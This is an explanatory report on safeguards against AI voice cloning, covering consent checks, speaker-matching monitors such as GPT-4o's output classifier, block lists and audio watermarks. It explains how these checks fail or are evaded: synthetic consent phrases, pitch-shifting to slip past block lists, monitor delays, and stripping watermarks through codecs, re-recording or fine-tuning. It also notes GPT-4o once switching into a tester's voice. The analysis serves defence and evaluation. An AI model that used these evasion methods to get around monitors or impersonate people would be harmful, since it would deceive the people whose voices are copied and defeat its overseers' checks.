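Account checks were equally weak at Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify, which asked new customers only for a name and an email address, as Claburn reported in The Register. In *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, Consumer Reports called for a technical way to confirm the speaker's consent. Its recommendations included a unique spoken statement for each clone, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

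The review was small and relied partly on companies' own reports, and some companies did not reply (Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning*). But one successful clone is enough to show that requiring users to tick a box does not prevent them from cloning a voice without consent. A larger sample would matter more for a check that sometimes works, because we would need to know how often it fails.

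In a third test of Speechify, in 2026, law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried its reading app and its Studio product for the Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated July 27 and addressed to state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission. They cloned the voices of a private person and of a public figure who had not licensed their voice to the company. Speechify displayed a script for the speaker to read but, according to the complaint, did not check whether the recording matched it. Users otherwise only had to tick a box, and they could open an account with just an email address.

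In Studio, the students cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and generated the message of a real January 2024 robocall that had discouraged people from voting in New Hampshire. They also generated scripts modelled on known scams, including a plea to a grandmother for bail money. The federation was arguing for legal action and gives no failure rates, but its account is specific enough for Speechify to test and respond to, and it is consistent with both earlier tests.

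Speechify has since tightened its consent checks for developers who build its voice cloning into their own products. Developers used to send only the speaker's name and email address. According to Speechify's *Migrating to verified voice-cloning consent*, they now request a phrase that works once and expires quickly. The speaker reads it aloud, and Speechify checks that the words are correct and that the voice matches the sample. Speechify switched off the old method on September 23, 2026, about eight weeks after the date of the complaint. It gave developers less notice than usual because it considered unverified cloning "a safety liability".

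This improves on asking for a name and an email address, but Speechify does not link the change to the complaint or extend it to Studio, where the students had cloned Biden. Clones made under the old rules still work. The developer's own software also records and submits the speech, so Speechify relies on the time limit to show that the speech is recent. An outside test of the new procedure would be more informative than another test of consent checkboxes.

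### Why a matched statement can still mislead

A speaker match offers little protection against a synthetic consent statement. The ZONOS3-Mini tests showed that a good clone can score as well as a genuine recording. Having employees listen to the statements would not solve the problem either, because listeners in the Barrington study often mistook clones for real speech. Requiring a fresh phrase prevents the reuse of an old recording, but a user could still generate the phrase with a text-to-speech model.

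The liveness check also makes mistakes. Suppose 1 in 1,000 cloning requests comes with a synthetic statement, and a detector catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 2% of genuine speakers. Among 100,000 requests, it would flag 90 synthetic statements and 1,998 genuine ones. Because about 96% of the people flagged would be honest, a company should ask them for more evidence, such as a video call or a signed contract, rather than close their accounts automatically.

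The person reading the statement may also be a willing helper who sounds like the target. The invented score distributions used earlier show how much this matters.

| Threshold | True speakers rejected | Random other people accepted | People with similar voices accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.3% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 0.60 | 16% | 0.18% | 4.8% |

At 0.50 the check looks accurate against random strangers, but it would accept one in five people from the group with similar voices. A company that publishes an error rate for its speaker match should therefore report how similar the test speakers' voices were. It also has to limit the number of attempts, as ElevenLabs does for professional clones, because every retry gives the wrong person another chance to pass.

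The check can also work as intended and still allow a clone that the speaker would object to. Someone may read a sentence about a "synthetic voice model" believing that it is for a training video, and later hear the clone in an advertisement. Lehrman and Sage say that Lovo's buyers similarly misled them about the purpose of their recordings. Every technical step would succeed because the speaker is real, present and willing. Only a description of the permitted uses can show that the speaker did not agree to that use.

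Someone who steals an account can bypass the consent check, since the voices stored there have already passed it. Google Cloud creates a further risk by giving the customer a voice cloning key, a string of text that represents the voice and that several devices can use at once. The customer therefore has to protect the key like a password. Any service could reduce the damage by requiring a second login factor and by alerting the customer when a voice that normally reads company training material starts making phone calls.

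### Storing and withdrawing permission

The stored record determines what anyone can later prove about consent. OpenAI's *List voice consents* shows that the company keeps each consent recording with an identifier, a creation time and a language. Microsoft's *Consents* describes a record that includes the speaker's name, the company's name, the project, and the dates of creation and last action. Neither record has a dedicated field for permitted uses, although a customer could write them in Microsoft's free-text description field.

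According to Speechify's *Voice cloning consent*, the company's new record contains the recording, the phrase and the speaker's full name. This is much better evidence of agreement than the old record, but it no longer includes the speaker's email address or any other contact details. Speechify therefore cannot use the record to tell people that a clone of their voice exists, or write to a known address to confirm that a request to withdraw is genuine.

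Withdrawal is difficult because the customer controls the account and the speaker usually doesn't have one. When speakers record the statement, a service could give them a private link to see who holds the clone and ask the company to disable it. Disabling the clone should stop new speech immediately but preserve the consent record, which both sides may need in a dispute. Google's arrangement makes disabling harder because customers store the keys themselves, so Google would have to refuse a withdrawn key each time someone tried to use it. No service can recall audio that a customer has already published.

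The speaker's right to withdraw also has to fit the contract. A publisher that has paid for a ten-hour audiobook will not accept terms that let the narrator cancel the clone for any reason after chapter six. A sensible contract would let the narrator stop unlicensed uses immediately, but require a notice period or repayment to end licensed ones.

### A narrator who licenses one title

Suppose a narrator lets a publisher clone her voice for the English audiobook of one novel. The licence runs until the end of 2027 and forbids advertising. In March 2027 a friend sends her a mattress advertisement in what sounds like her voice.

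If a narrator accuses a publisher of cloning her voice without consent, the publisher could reply that the voice isn't hers, that somebody else cloned her, or that the licence allowed it. A high similarity score would help her only against the first reply. It could not distinguish the publisher's clone from one a stranger made from a shop-bought copy of one of her earlier audiobooks. She needs several records together to answer all three replies.

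| Record | What it would prove | What it would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Signed licence and any later changes | The title, language, dates and uses she agreed to | Whether anyone broke the terms |
| Consent recording | That she agreed to a clone | The limits, unless the statement included them |
| Service's log of generated speech, with text, time and voice identifier | That this clone produced the sentences in the advertisement | Who was using the account |
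| Login records | Which employee, contractor or intruder made the request | Whether the publisher approved it |
| Manuscript of the novel | That the sentences do not come from the book | Nothing, if the words are plainly about mattresses |
| Copy of the advertisement, with dates and invoices | Where the audio appeared and who paid for it | Which clone produced it |

The log is the most important record because it connects the advertisement to her clone. A watermark could also connect them. Microsoft watermarks speech from its personal voices to identify which voice produced it. ElevenLabs said in 2024 that it could trace generated audio to the account that made it, and that only customers verified through their bank details could use its cloning tools.

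The case would be harder if the advertisement used a passage from the novel. The log would then contain only text the publisher was allowed to generate, and the breach would be using the audio in an advertisement. Her licence therefore has to restrict how the publisher distributes the audio as well as what it makes the clone say.

The consent recording might even help the publisher, because if she read Google's or OpenAI's sentence, it contains a general permission that doesn't mention a novel, a date or advertising. The signed licence should state that it takes priority over the recording. Keeping the licence and recording together is also useful, and BeyondWords' *Instant voice cloning* allows this. The audio publishing service asks the speaker for a verification statement and lets the customer attach contracts or other written consent. With Microsoft's service, the publisher could open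 a separate project for each title, so that a request for different text would stand out.

The service may not keep the log. OpenAI makes speech from its GPT-Live models eligible for its Zero Data Retention setting, which does not cover the creation of voices. If the publisher uses this setting, OpenAI might have proof that the publisher made a clone but no record of what the clone said. The narrator can ask for a clause that requires the publisher to keep its own log, lets her inspect it, and treats a missing log as evidence against the publisher. Without that last provision, a publisher that had misused her voice would benefit from deleting the log.

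## Comparing speakers automatically to block unapproved voices

A consent check happens once, when a customer creates a voice, so it can't stop an assistant from switching to its user's voice mid-conversation. Some impersonators will also get past the check. A service can also compare voices automatically, either while the model is speaking or when a customer uploads a clip.

An allow-list check compares the model's speech with the one voice it should be using. It can stop an imitation of anyone, because the software does not need to identify who is being imitated, but it works only if the service already knows which voice is right. When customers may bring in new voices, the service can instead search a block list for a match to each upload, or to the speech generated from it, though this can protect only people on the list.

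### From enrolment to a decision

Both designs start with enrolment, in which the developer records the approved or protected voice and stores speaker embeddings computed from the recordings. Several recordings work much better than one. *VoxBlink2* (Lin, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) searched a list of 600 people for the speaker of a new clip, with the threshold set so that 0.1% of clips from unlisted people caused a false alarm. The search found 69% of the listed speakers when each had one enrolled clip, and 92% when each had five. Longer recordings also help, although *VoxWatch* (Peri, Sadjadi and Garcia-Romero, 2023) found little benefit beyond about 30 seconds. For a preset voice, the developer should enrol the model's own output, including laughter and whispering, because the software will have to recognise that output.

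While the model speaks, the software removes silence and cuts the audio into short, overlapping windows, for example two-second windows that start every half second. It then scores each window's embedding against the enrolled voice. To search a block list, it repeats this calculation for everyone on the list and keeps the highest score.

The software smooths the scores over time so that one odd window doesn't end a conversation. Suppose an allow-list check uses one-second windows and a threshold of 0.55, and the preset voice normally scores about 0.70. The assistant laughs, and the scores run 0.71, 0.68, 0.42, 0.70, 0.66. A rule that acted on single windows would stop the assistant at the laugh, but the average of any three neighbouring scores stays above 0.59. If the model instead starts copying the user's voice, the scores might run 0.71, 0.68, 0.30, 0.27. The three-window average is still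 0.56 after the first bad window and falls below the threshold, to 0.42, only after the second, so smoothing lets through another second of the user's voice.

The software can also combine embeddings before scoring them. For recordings of several people, *Who Spoke When in Multi-Conversation* (2026) describes pooling short segments that seem to come from the same speaker so they act like one longer clip. A live check should pool only the last few seconds, because after a minute of the correct voice, two seconds of somebody else's would hardly change the average.

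Once the smoothed score crosses the threshold, the service can end the conversation, or it can interrupt the model and have it repeat the sentence in the approved voice. Ending the conversation is safer if the fault is likely to recur, but it makes false alarms more annoying.

### How much speech the software needs

Checking shorter stretches of audio lets a system stop an unapproved voice sooner but provides less evidence of who is speaking. *FineSpeaker* (2026) and *Beyond Short Segments* (Kang, Cho and Kim, 2026) report the equal error rate for shortened clips. The English figures in both papers come from the same collection of celebrity interviews.

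| Length of clip | ReDimNet-B4, English | ReDimNet-B4, Chinese | Kang and colleagues' conventional network, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole clip | 0.57% | 7.5% | 0.97% |
| 3 seconds | not given | not given | 2.4% |
| 2 seconds | 1.6% | 13.8% | 5.2% |
| 1 second | 4.2% | 17.6% | 18.4% |
| 0.5 seconds | 11.3% | 23.1% | not given |

In English, ReDimNet-B4 makes about seven times as many errors with one second of speech as with a whole clip. It does worse on the Chinese recordings, so a developer who had seen only the English results would badly overestimate its accuracy. The Chinese recordings are a different test, however, so the gap does not show that Chinese speakers are harder to tell apart.

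These rates apply to a single decision, but a conversation in which an assistant speaks for five minutes contains 300 one-second windows of its speech. At a false alarm rate of 4.2% per window, the software would raise about 13 false alarms in each such conversation. To interrupt only 1 in 25 of these conversations by mistake, it would need a rate of about 1 in 7,000 per window, if the errors are independent. A preset voice is probably easier to recognise than these figures suggest, because it varies less than a celebrity's voice does between interviews. Still, a service cannot sensibly act on each second of speech by itself.

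Developers can train a network for short clips, but it may then do worse on longer ones. Kang and colleagues reduced the error rate on one-second clips from 18.4% to 8.3%, but on three-second clips their network had an error rate of 3.2%, compared with 2.4% for the conventional one. A service could use such a network for the first second and a conventional one after that. The network in *FineSpeaker* can produce a new embedding every 20 milliseconds, but each one draws on about a second of surrounding sound, half of which comes afterwards. A live check using it would therefore run at least half a second behind the speech.

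Delays can disrupt a conversation. GPT-4o takes 0.32 seconds on average to respond to speech, according to OpenAI. If the service held back each reply until the software had two seconds of speech to judge, users would wait about seven times as long. If the model generates speech faster than the user hears it, the software can check ahead of playback with little delay. Otherwise, the user will hear some of the wrong voice before the check can stop it. In the test clip where GPT-4o suddenly said "No!", that word was probably too short for a reliable decision, but the sentence that followed in the tester's voice gave the software more speech to judge.

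### GPT-4o's output classifier

OpenAI's 2024 classifier for GPT-4o, which checks audio as the model generates it, is the best-documented allow-list check. OpenAI reports the classifier's precision (the share of flags that were correct) and recall (the share of real deviations from the approved voices that it flagged).

| Language of the conversation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.96 | 1.0 |
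| Other languages | 0.95 | 1.0 |

The test clips included speech in other preset voices, cases where the model had used a voice from the prompt, and assorted recordings of people. Most of these are probably complete changes of speaker, which are easier to detect than gradual drift or a single word in another voice. OpenAI says the system caught 100% of "meaningful" deviations, but doesn't define "meaningful" or give the number of clips. If the test had 100 deviations and the classifier missed none, the true miss rate could still be about 3%.

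OpenAI also acknowledged that the system may needlessly disconnect conversations that are not in English. The difference between 0.96 and 0.95 seems too small to explain why users speaking other languages had a noticeably worse experience. Real conversations may contain accents or changes of language that the test lacked.

There is less information about OpenAI's newer models. For GPT-Live, OpenAI checks the output during the conversation and can interrupt a response, play a spoken safety message or end the call. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) says that safeguards prevent the model from imitating a real person's voice. Neither document gives precision or recall for matching speakers, so it is unclear whether the check has improved. The check may also have become harder, because businesses can now create their own voices for GPT-Live, and an allow-list check would have to enrol each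 one.

### When real deviations are rare

A precision of 0.96 sounds as if only 4% of disconnections would be mistakes. That was true of the test, but precision depends on how many of the clips contain a real deviation, and OpenAI does not give that share. When recall is 1.0,

false alarm rate = (deviations / normal conversations) × (1/precision − 1)

If half of the English test clips were deviations, the false positive rate would be 1 × (1/0.96 − 1), or about 4.2%. At that rate, if 1 in 10,000 conversations in real use contained a deviation, the classifier would flag that conversation and about 417 normal ones, so about one flag in 400 would be correct.

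The result depends heavily on the assumed share of deviations in the test. If they made up a tenth of it, the false alarm rate would be about 0.46%, and about one flag in 47 would be correct. This seems closer to the truth, because users would surely have complained if the assistant had wrongly ended 1 conversation in 24. OpenAI says that more than 150 million people a week use ChatGPT's voice features, including dictation. Even at the lower rate, if 100 million of them had one conversation each, the classifier would interrupt about 460,000 conversations by mistake every week to stop 10,000 real deviations.

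These mistakes would do less harm if the service responded more mildly to the first flag. It could regenerate the sentence in the correct voice, then run a slower, more accurate network on a longer stretch of audio before ending the call. If that network confirmed every real deviation but also 1 in 10 false alarms, about one in six confirmed flags would be correct. The second check would help less if both networks tended to make the same mistakes.

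### How errors grow with the list

Listed voices may be rare among uploads too, and a block-list search also produces more false alarms as its list grows. If the comparisons are independent,

chance of a wrong match = 1 − (1 − false alarm rate per comparison)^(people on the list)

With 10,000 people on the list, a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000 per comparison would block about 9.5% of innocent voices, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 would block about 63%. To block only 1% of innocent voices, the rate would have to be about 1 in a million.

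Real voices behave slightly better than this formula predicts. Peri and colleagues tested lists drawn from 1,211 celebrities, using five-second clips and a threshold at which the search missed 5% of listed speakers. With a publicly available network, 2.4% of unlisted speakers' clips matched someone on a list of 50 people, and 16.1% matched someone on a list of 500. Independent comparisons would have given about 22% for the longer list:

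1 − (1 − 0.024)^10 ≈ 22%

One likely reason for the difference is that someone who sounds like one listed person often sounds like several, so some of the additional matches are for people the shorter list would have blocked anyway.

A better network helps more with long lists than its error rate on single pairs suggests. On single pairs, the public network had an equal error rate of 1.02%, and a larger network that Peri and colleagues trained had 0.41%. Against a list of 1,210 people, the larger network wrongly matched only 3.7% of clips, a far smaller share than the public network did against a list of 500. Calibration that took account of factors such as noise reduced this to 2.9%. On the longest list, averaging the scores of two different networks produced 44% fewer false alarms than the better network alone.

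Lin and colleagues tested longer lists, with five enrolled clips per person. The table shows the share of listed speakers their search found at two false alarm rates for the whole search.

| People on the list | Found, with 0.1% false alarms | Found, with 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 97% | 98% |
| 600 | 92% | 95% |
| 6,000 | 25% | 87% |

The drop to 25% may be partly due to wrong labels. The clips came from a cleaned version of an older collection that software had gathered from YouTube, and a manual check of a sample from that older collection found that only 72% of the labels were right. If a supposedly unlisted speaker was actually on the list, a correct match counted as a false alarm, and a few such errors would matter a lot when the limit is 0.1%.

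Even so, the table gives an idea of what a service could expect. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 uploads contain a listed person's voice. With 600 people on the list and 0.1% false alarms, the search would catch 92 of the 100 and wrongly flag about 100 other uploads, so nearly half of the flags would be correct. With 6,000 people and 1% false alarms, it would catch 87 and wrongly flag about 1,000, so only 8% of the flags would be correct. Staff could review the flags from the shorter list and ask those customers for proof of consent, but the longer list would mostly create work for honest customers.

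A badly chosen threshold can do more damage than a long list of people to block, as happened when Lertpetchpun and colleagues tested a filter with a threshold of 0.86 and only one person on the list.

### Who is on the lists

ElevenLabs calls its block list "no-go voices". Someone used the company's software to make the fake Joe Biden robocall before the 2024 New Hampshire primary, according to OPB's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* (2024).

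ElevenLabs has described the list in different ways. *What are No-Go Voices?* says that it covers "prominent public figures", while another version of the page mentions only political figures, including those in American and British elections. *An update on our preparation for elections* says that it includes hundreds of candidates, officials, other political figures and celebrities. A list of about that size worked well in Lin and colleagues' test.

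The help page doesn't list the protected people, the criteria for choosing them, or a way to ask to be added. The company writes only that it is evaluating more voices and working to extend the safeguard to other languages. Keeping the list secret helps somewhat, because an impersonator can't simply look up who is missing. But the campaigners who tested ElevenLabs in May 2024 needed only eight names to find a gap in its coverage of EU politicians. Secrecy also keeps politicians from finding out that they are unprotected.

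OpenAI does not mention a block list in its instructions for custom voices. Searching one would be particularly useful for voices that customers create from a written description, because the service has no speaker whose consent it could check. The search would have to examine the generated speech, since the customer does not upload a recording.

A list of blocked voices also needs exceptions. A politician may want to license her own voice for an audiobook, and blocking it outright would stop her as well as her impersonators. She should be able to prove her identity and approve a particular account while staying on the list.

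### Relatives, sound-alikes and disguised voices

People who naturally sound like someone on the list are the most likely to face false alarms. Sholokhov, Kinnunen and colleagues (2020) studied how close the nearest sound-alike in a large population would be in *Extrapolating False Alarm Rates in Automatic Speaker Verification*. They scored same-gender pairs among 2,000 speakers and extended the results to larger groups with a statistical model. A system that accepted a random stranger about 1% of the time might accept the closest of 100,000 strangers about half the time.

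The researchers were considering attackers who could search the internet for a person with a suitable voice, but the same result means the software could also block innocent customers. If a service has 100,000 customers of a listed singer's gender, the software might block about half of one customer's recordings. This estimate extrapolates far beyond the researchers' data, which covered 1,000 strangers, and newer networks make fewer errors. But a singer's sister could easily sound more like the singer than any stranger would.

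The service could let the sister clone her own voice after she shows an identity document and records a live statement. But a hired sound-alike, such as Bette Midler's former backing singer, could pass the same test because she is also a real person who consents. The service would also have to consider how the customer uses the voice, because an advertisement that hints at the famous singer is a problem even if the recordings are of someone else.

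Disguise causes the opposite error, in which the service fails to detect a listed voice. An impersonator could raise the pitch of a politician's speech before uploading it, generate a new sentence, and then lower that sentence's pitch. Neither the upload nor the service's output would sound much like the politician. The service could compare several pitch-shifted versions of each clip with the list, but each extra version would require more comparisons and increase the chance of a false alarm. Simpler changes, such as the treble filter that defeated one older system, may also work against some networks.

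Singing voices are difficult to compare because networks trained on speech have had few examples of long notes or large jumps in pitch. A service that generates songs should enrol singers from recordings of both speech and song, and measure its errors separately for each. OpenAI blocked GPT-4o output that contained music and, during a limited early release of the voice feature, also instructed the model not to sing at all. It took these steps because of copyright, but they also avoided much of the problem of checking voices in songs.

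### The privacy cost of a block list

An allow-list check needs stored embeddings only for the preset voices, whose actors have contracts with the company, while a block-list search needs them for everyone it protects and must compute an embedding from every upload it examines.

When a company checks a recording against a block list, it also identifies people by voice, which OpenAI describes as a privacy and surveillance risk. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests for such identification, and the released model refused in 98% of the test cases where it should have, up from 83% for an early version. In a preliminary analysis, Peri and colleagues found that once their block-list software had correctly detected that a speaker was on the list, it could name the person with more than 99% precision. Anyone who controlled such a system could add a journalist or a protester to the list and search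 for them in recordings that customers had uploaded for other reasons.

A company can reduce this risk by deleting each upload's embedding right after the search, limiting who can add names, and using the list for nothing else. It should also avoid storing embeddings of the type its own speech model accepts, because anyone who stole them might be able to imitate the voices of the people on the list.

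Storing voiceprints also raises a consent problem. A private person who applies for protection can agree to it, but a politician whom the company adds on its own initiative has not. Under Illinois's voiceprint law, the company may need permission from everyone whose recordings it searches, as well as from the people on the list.

ElevenLabs says it wants to work with industry partners to extend its safeguards. A shared list of protected voices would spare people from registering with every company. But embeddings from different networks are not interchangeable, so the companies would have to agree on one network or exchange the original recordings. A single leak would then expose the data of everyone on the list.

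### Protecting everyone or only the famous

The reasons for listing only famous people are mostly practical. A fake statement by a head of government can mislead millions of voters, and a list of a few hundred people causes few false alarms. Clean recordings of famous people are also available, which makes their voices easier both to enrol and to clone.

A blocklist of celebrity voices leaves out many people who need protection, such as a grandson whose voice a scammer imitates to ask for bail money. It also leaves out most people with legal rights, since Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects every individual, as the NO FAKES bill would. The celebrities on the list also tend to come from the countries the company pays attention to.

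A list of everyone would be fairer in principle but would not work with current technology. With a million people on the list, keeping wrong blocks to 1% would require a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100 million per comparison. Iris scanners can search lists of that size accurately, as Peri and colleagues point out, but no result in the voice tests is close to that accuracy. The company would also have to collect a million voiceprints, many of them from people who would rather risk being impersonated than give a technology company a permanent record of their voice.

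Allow-list and consent checks protect the general public better than a block list because each check needs only one comparison, so accuracy does not fall as more people seek protection. Services could then reserve the block list for a few hundred people at particular risk and let anyone apply for a place. Someone whose former partner has already cloned their voice has a stronger claim to a place than a film star who is imitated mostly in jokes.

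## Watermarks in generated speech and protective noise in real recordings

Some imitations will get past consent checks and voice comparisons. If the generated speech carries a watermark, software can later recognise it as synthetic and sometimes trace it to a particular model or account. The watermark doesn't stop a model from copying a voice.

Speakers add protective noise to their recordings before publishing them, so that voice models copy their voices poorly. Listeners are not supposed to notice either the noise or a watermark, and both methods fail if later processing removes what was added.

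### How AudioSeal marks and detects speech

AudioSeal is an open watermarking system from Meta. *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking* (San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) describes its two jointly trained neural networks, here called the embedder and the detector.

1. The embedder takes finished speech, a waveform s, and computes a faint second waveform δ of the same length.
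2. The software adds them, so the published audio is s + δ.
3. When someone later checks a clip, the detector gives each sample (1/16,000 of a second) a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of the mark.
4. The software averages the scores and by default treats a clip as marked if the average is above 0.5.
5. If the mark carries a message, the detector also reads its 16 bits, which can identify the version of the model.

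People rarely hear a quiet sound when a louder one occupies the same pitch range at the same moment. Training therefore encourages the embedder to place the mark under the loudest parts of the speech. Listeners rated the quality of marked clips at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 80 for the originals, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

While training the detector, the researchers also replaced parts of the marked speech with silence or unmarked audio. It learned to locate the mark as well as detect it, which would help if someone inserted one cloned sentence into a genuine interview.

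San Roman and colleagues tested AudioSeal on 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked clips, using 14 kinds of editing and compression. On average, it detected 98% of marked clips and wrongly flagged 4% of unmarked ones. However, they chose the best threshold separately for each kind of edit, while a real service would have to use one threshold without knowing what had been done to a clip.

### How often a message matches by chance

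A detector can also decide whether a clip is marked by comparing the bits it reads with a known message. If unmarked audio produces random bits, the chance that all 16 match is

1 / 2^16 = 1 / 65,536

This is about 15 in a million. On a platform that handles a billion clips a day, it would mean about 15,000 false matches daily.

Editing can change some bits, so a practical test has to tolerate a few errors. For a message of k bits with up to e errors, the chance of a false match is

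[C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, e)] / 2^k

Here C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i of k bits. With 16 bits and one permitted error, the result is (1 + 16) / 65,536, or about 259 in a million. The table also shows how many genuine marks the test would recognise if editing changed 5% of the bits at random, which is an illustrative assumption.

| Errors allowed | 16 bits: false matches per million | 16 bits: genuine marks recognised | 32 bits: false matches per million | 32 bits: genuine marks recognised |
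|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 44% | 0.0002 | 19% |
| 1 | 259 | 81% | 0.008 | 52% |
| 2 | 2,090 | 96% | 0.12 | 79% |
| 4 | 38,400 | over 99% | 9.7 | 98% |

A 32-bit message with four permitted errors is better in both respects than a 16-bit message that must match exactly. But a longer message is harder to hide. *P2Mark* (Ren, Yi and colleagues, 2025) reports that in one system, doubling the message from 16 to 32 bits lowered the PESQ score from 3.21 to 3.04. PESQ is an automatic measure of speech quality with a maximum of about 4.5.

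Giving each customer a different message also creates a risk of false matches. If a company has assigned 10,000 of the 65,536 possible messages, random bits will match one of its customers' messages about 15% of the time. AudioSeal reduces this risk by first using a separate score to decide whether a clip is marked.

Even so, identifying the right source is difficult. In a test with edited clips and 10,000 possible messages, AudioSeal identified the correct message for 56% of clips. Among the clips it detected as marked, it identified the wrong message about 12% of the time. A company that closed accounts on this evidence alone would close the wrong account in roughly one case in eight, so it should first check its log of what the account generated.

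The formula also assumes that unmarked audio produces 0 and 1 equally often. San Roman and colleagues tested this on 10,000 genuine clips with WavMark, another watermarking system, and found that its detector returned 0 much more often than 1. If a detector returned 0 for 70% of bits, a message of 16 zeros would match by chance 0.7^16 of the time, or about 3,300 times in a million. Developers therefore need to measure false alarms on real recordings.

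### SynthID and provenance records

Google DeepMind says that SynthID, Google's watermark, can scan audio, images, video and text to help users determine whether Google's AI tools generated all or part of the content. The trade publication PPC Land reports that SynthID places its signal in the sound itself and that Google uses it to mark speech from Gemini 3.5 Live Translate. Google's checker can identify which seconds of a soundtrack carry the mark. Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS, announced in April 2026, also has built-in watermarking, according to The AI Report's *Google Launches Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS with Enhanced Voice Control*.

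A shared watermark would spare users from trying a separate checker for every company. MagicShot's *SynthID AI Watermark Hits Google Search and Chrome at I/O 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Kakao and ElevenLabs have signed on to SynthID, which has marked 60,000 years' worth of audio.

A company can also attach a provenance record, a signed statement of which tool made a file and any later edits. The best-known standard is C2PA, whose records appear to users as Content Credentials. A record can hold far more than 16 bits, and its digital signature reveals tampering. Broadcasters can sign genuine recordings too, which helps when someone falsely claims that one is a clone.

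These records are vulnerable because they are separate from the sound itself. Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) note in *SoK* that processing can easily strip or lose metadata, the descriptive information stored in a file. Re-recording a clip from a loudspeaker also loses the record. A company can combine the two methods by putting a short identifier in the watermark and the full record in a database.

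### What survives compression and re-recording

The better watermarks now mostly survive ordinary compression. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (Juvela, 2026) tested AudioSeal, WavMark and a new watermark on 1,000 clips. The table shows the percentage of marked clips each system detected at a threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of unmarked clips.

| What happened to the audio | AudioSeal | WavMark | New watermark |
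|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| MP3 at 32 kilobits per second | 100% | 100% | 87% |
| Added background noise | 99.9% | 98% | 89% |
| Simulated room echo | 82% | 100% | 25% |
| EnCodec at 6 kilobits per second | 63% | 0.5% | 98% |
| Four other neural codecs | 1–2% | 0–2% | 63–84% |

EnCodec and the four others in the last row are neural codecs, networks that reduce sound to a compact code and then regenerate the sound from it. According to *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026), this process can severely disrupt marks added to finished audio. This is probably because codecs are trained to reproduce what people hear, which doesn't require preserving an inaudible signal. A detection rate of 1% here is no better than the false alarm rate, so the mark is effectively undetectable.

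This could also happen by accident, because engineers build these codecs partly to send speech over slow connections. If phone or messaging services adopt them widely, watermarks may disappear when people forward a clip.

Juvela made the new watermark more durable by training it on marked speech passed through two of the four neural codecs in the last row. The watermark also survived the other two codecs fairly well. It did badly with room echo, which suggests that developers need to train for every kind of damage they expect.

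Whether a watermark survives a codec also depends on the codec's settings. In Juvela's test of another codec, DAC, at one setting, AudioSeal remained detectable in every clip. *Latent Audio Watermarking for Robustness to Neural Codec Resynthesis* (2026) reports AudioSeal detection rates of 55%, 77% and 91% at three DAC settings, with no false alarms. A developer's claim that a mark "survives DAC" is therefore incomplete without the setting and the detection rate.

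Making a watermark more durable can reduce sound quality. *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions* (2026) reports PESQ scores of 4.37 for AudioSeal and 3.03 for a mark designed to survive reconstruction. Juvela's new mark avoided this loss, scoring 4.39, and listeners rated its audio about the same as the originals.

Playing a marked clip aloud and re-recording it damages the watermark more than the simulated echo does. Wen and colleagues played marked clips through a laptop's speaker and recorded them with its microphone. At half a metre, only WavMark and Timbre kept most of their watermark bits. The other seven systems fell to around 50% of bits correct, the same as guessing. At 2.5 and 5 metres, most systems were below 60%. The researchers used only five clips per system, so the exact figures are uncertain, but a clip filmed from a television across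 the room probably can't be traced by its watermark.

### Deliberate removal

The re-recording test was part of a study of nine watermarking systems and 22 kinds of damage. No system survived every kind. After one common type of audio edit, which kept the sound quality high, every system recovered less than 60% of its watermark bits correctly. Voice-conversion software, which regenerates speech in a chosen voice, reduced this to about 50% for all seven systems tested with it.

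San Roman and colleagues recommend keeping the detector's weights secret. In their tests, an attacker who had the weights could defeat detection with little loss of quality, while attackers without them had to damage the speech noticeably. A hosted checker follows this advice because users can upload clips without receiving the detector.

Keeping watermarking systems secret now looks less effective. In *SweepMark*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) removed four kinds of watermark without access to any of the systems, with average success rates of 92% and 96% on two collections of speech. *ScrambleMark* (2026) describes an attack that also worked against commercial watermarks without using their detectors. A watermark may still catch careless users, but a determined impersonator can probably remove it.

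Better recovery of damaged messages would help. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction*, built a mark into the generation process and recovered 87.6% of its bits on average after various models had reconstructed the audio. At that rate, a 32-bit message would contain about four errors on average, which is the limit for the most tolerant test in the earlier table. Many clips would have more errors than that and fail.

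A company can't fix the watermarks in clips it has already released, so if someone later finds a way to remove those watermarks, all the clips become vulnerable.

### Watermarks in open models

Resemble AI's open speech model Chatterbox adds a watermark called Perth to its finished audio in a separate step. Ren and colleagues point out that users of open software can skip such a step by changing a few lines of code, which leaves no watermark to remove. The same is true when separate code feeds the mark into the model as an extra input.

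Their method, P2Mark, puts the mark into the weights of the part of the model that produces the waveform. The developer first trains two small matrices, A and B, and leaves the original weights W₀ unchanged. The message determines a third matrix, S, and the developer publishes only the sum:

W = W₀ + BSA

The published file therefore contains no separate watermarking step to delete. The developer needs to train A and B only once, because they can change the message before release by calculating a new S.

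In tests on two waveform generators, the detector recovered all 16 bits from unedited speech. On one of them, HiFi-GAN, adding the mark lowered PESQ only from 3.25 to 3.21. In tests by Liu, Li and Yin (*VocBulwark*, 2026), an earlier method that retrained HiFi-GAN to produce a fixed mark lowered PESQ much more, from 3.66 to 2.59.

Ren and colleagues say that users cannot remove or alter the mark once the weights are public. This is probably too strong, because anyone with the weights can train them further or replace the marked part. In text models, the best method in *OpenMarkX* (2025) still allowed 70% detection after 300 steps of further training but only 37% after 1,500, with false alarms on 5% of unmarked text. Speech models may behave differently, so a developer should test whether the mark survives further training before relying on it.

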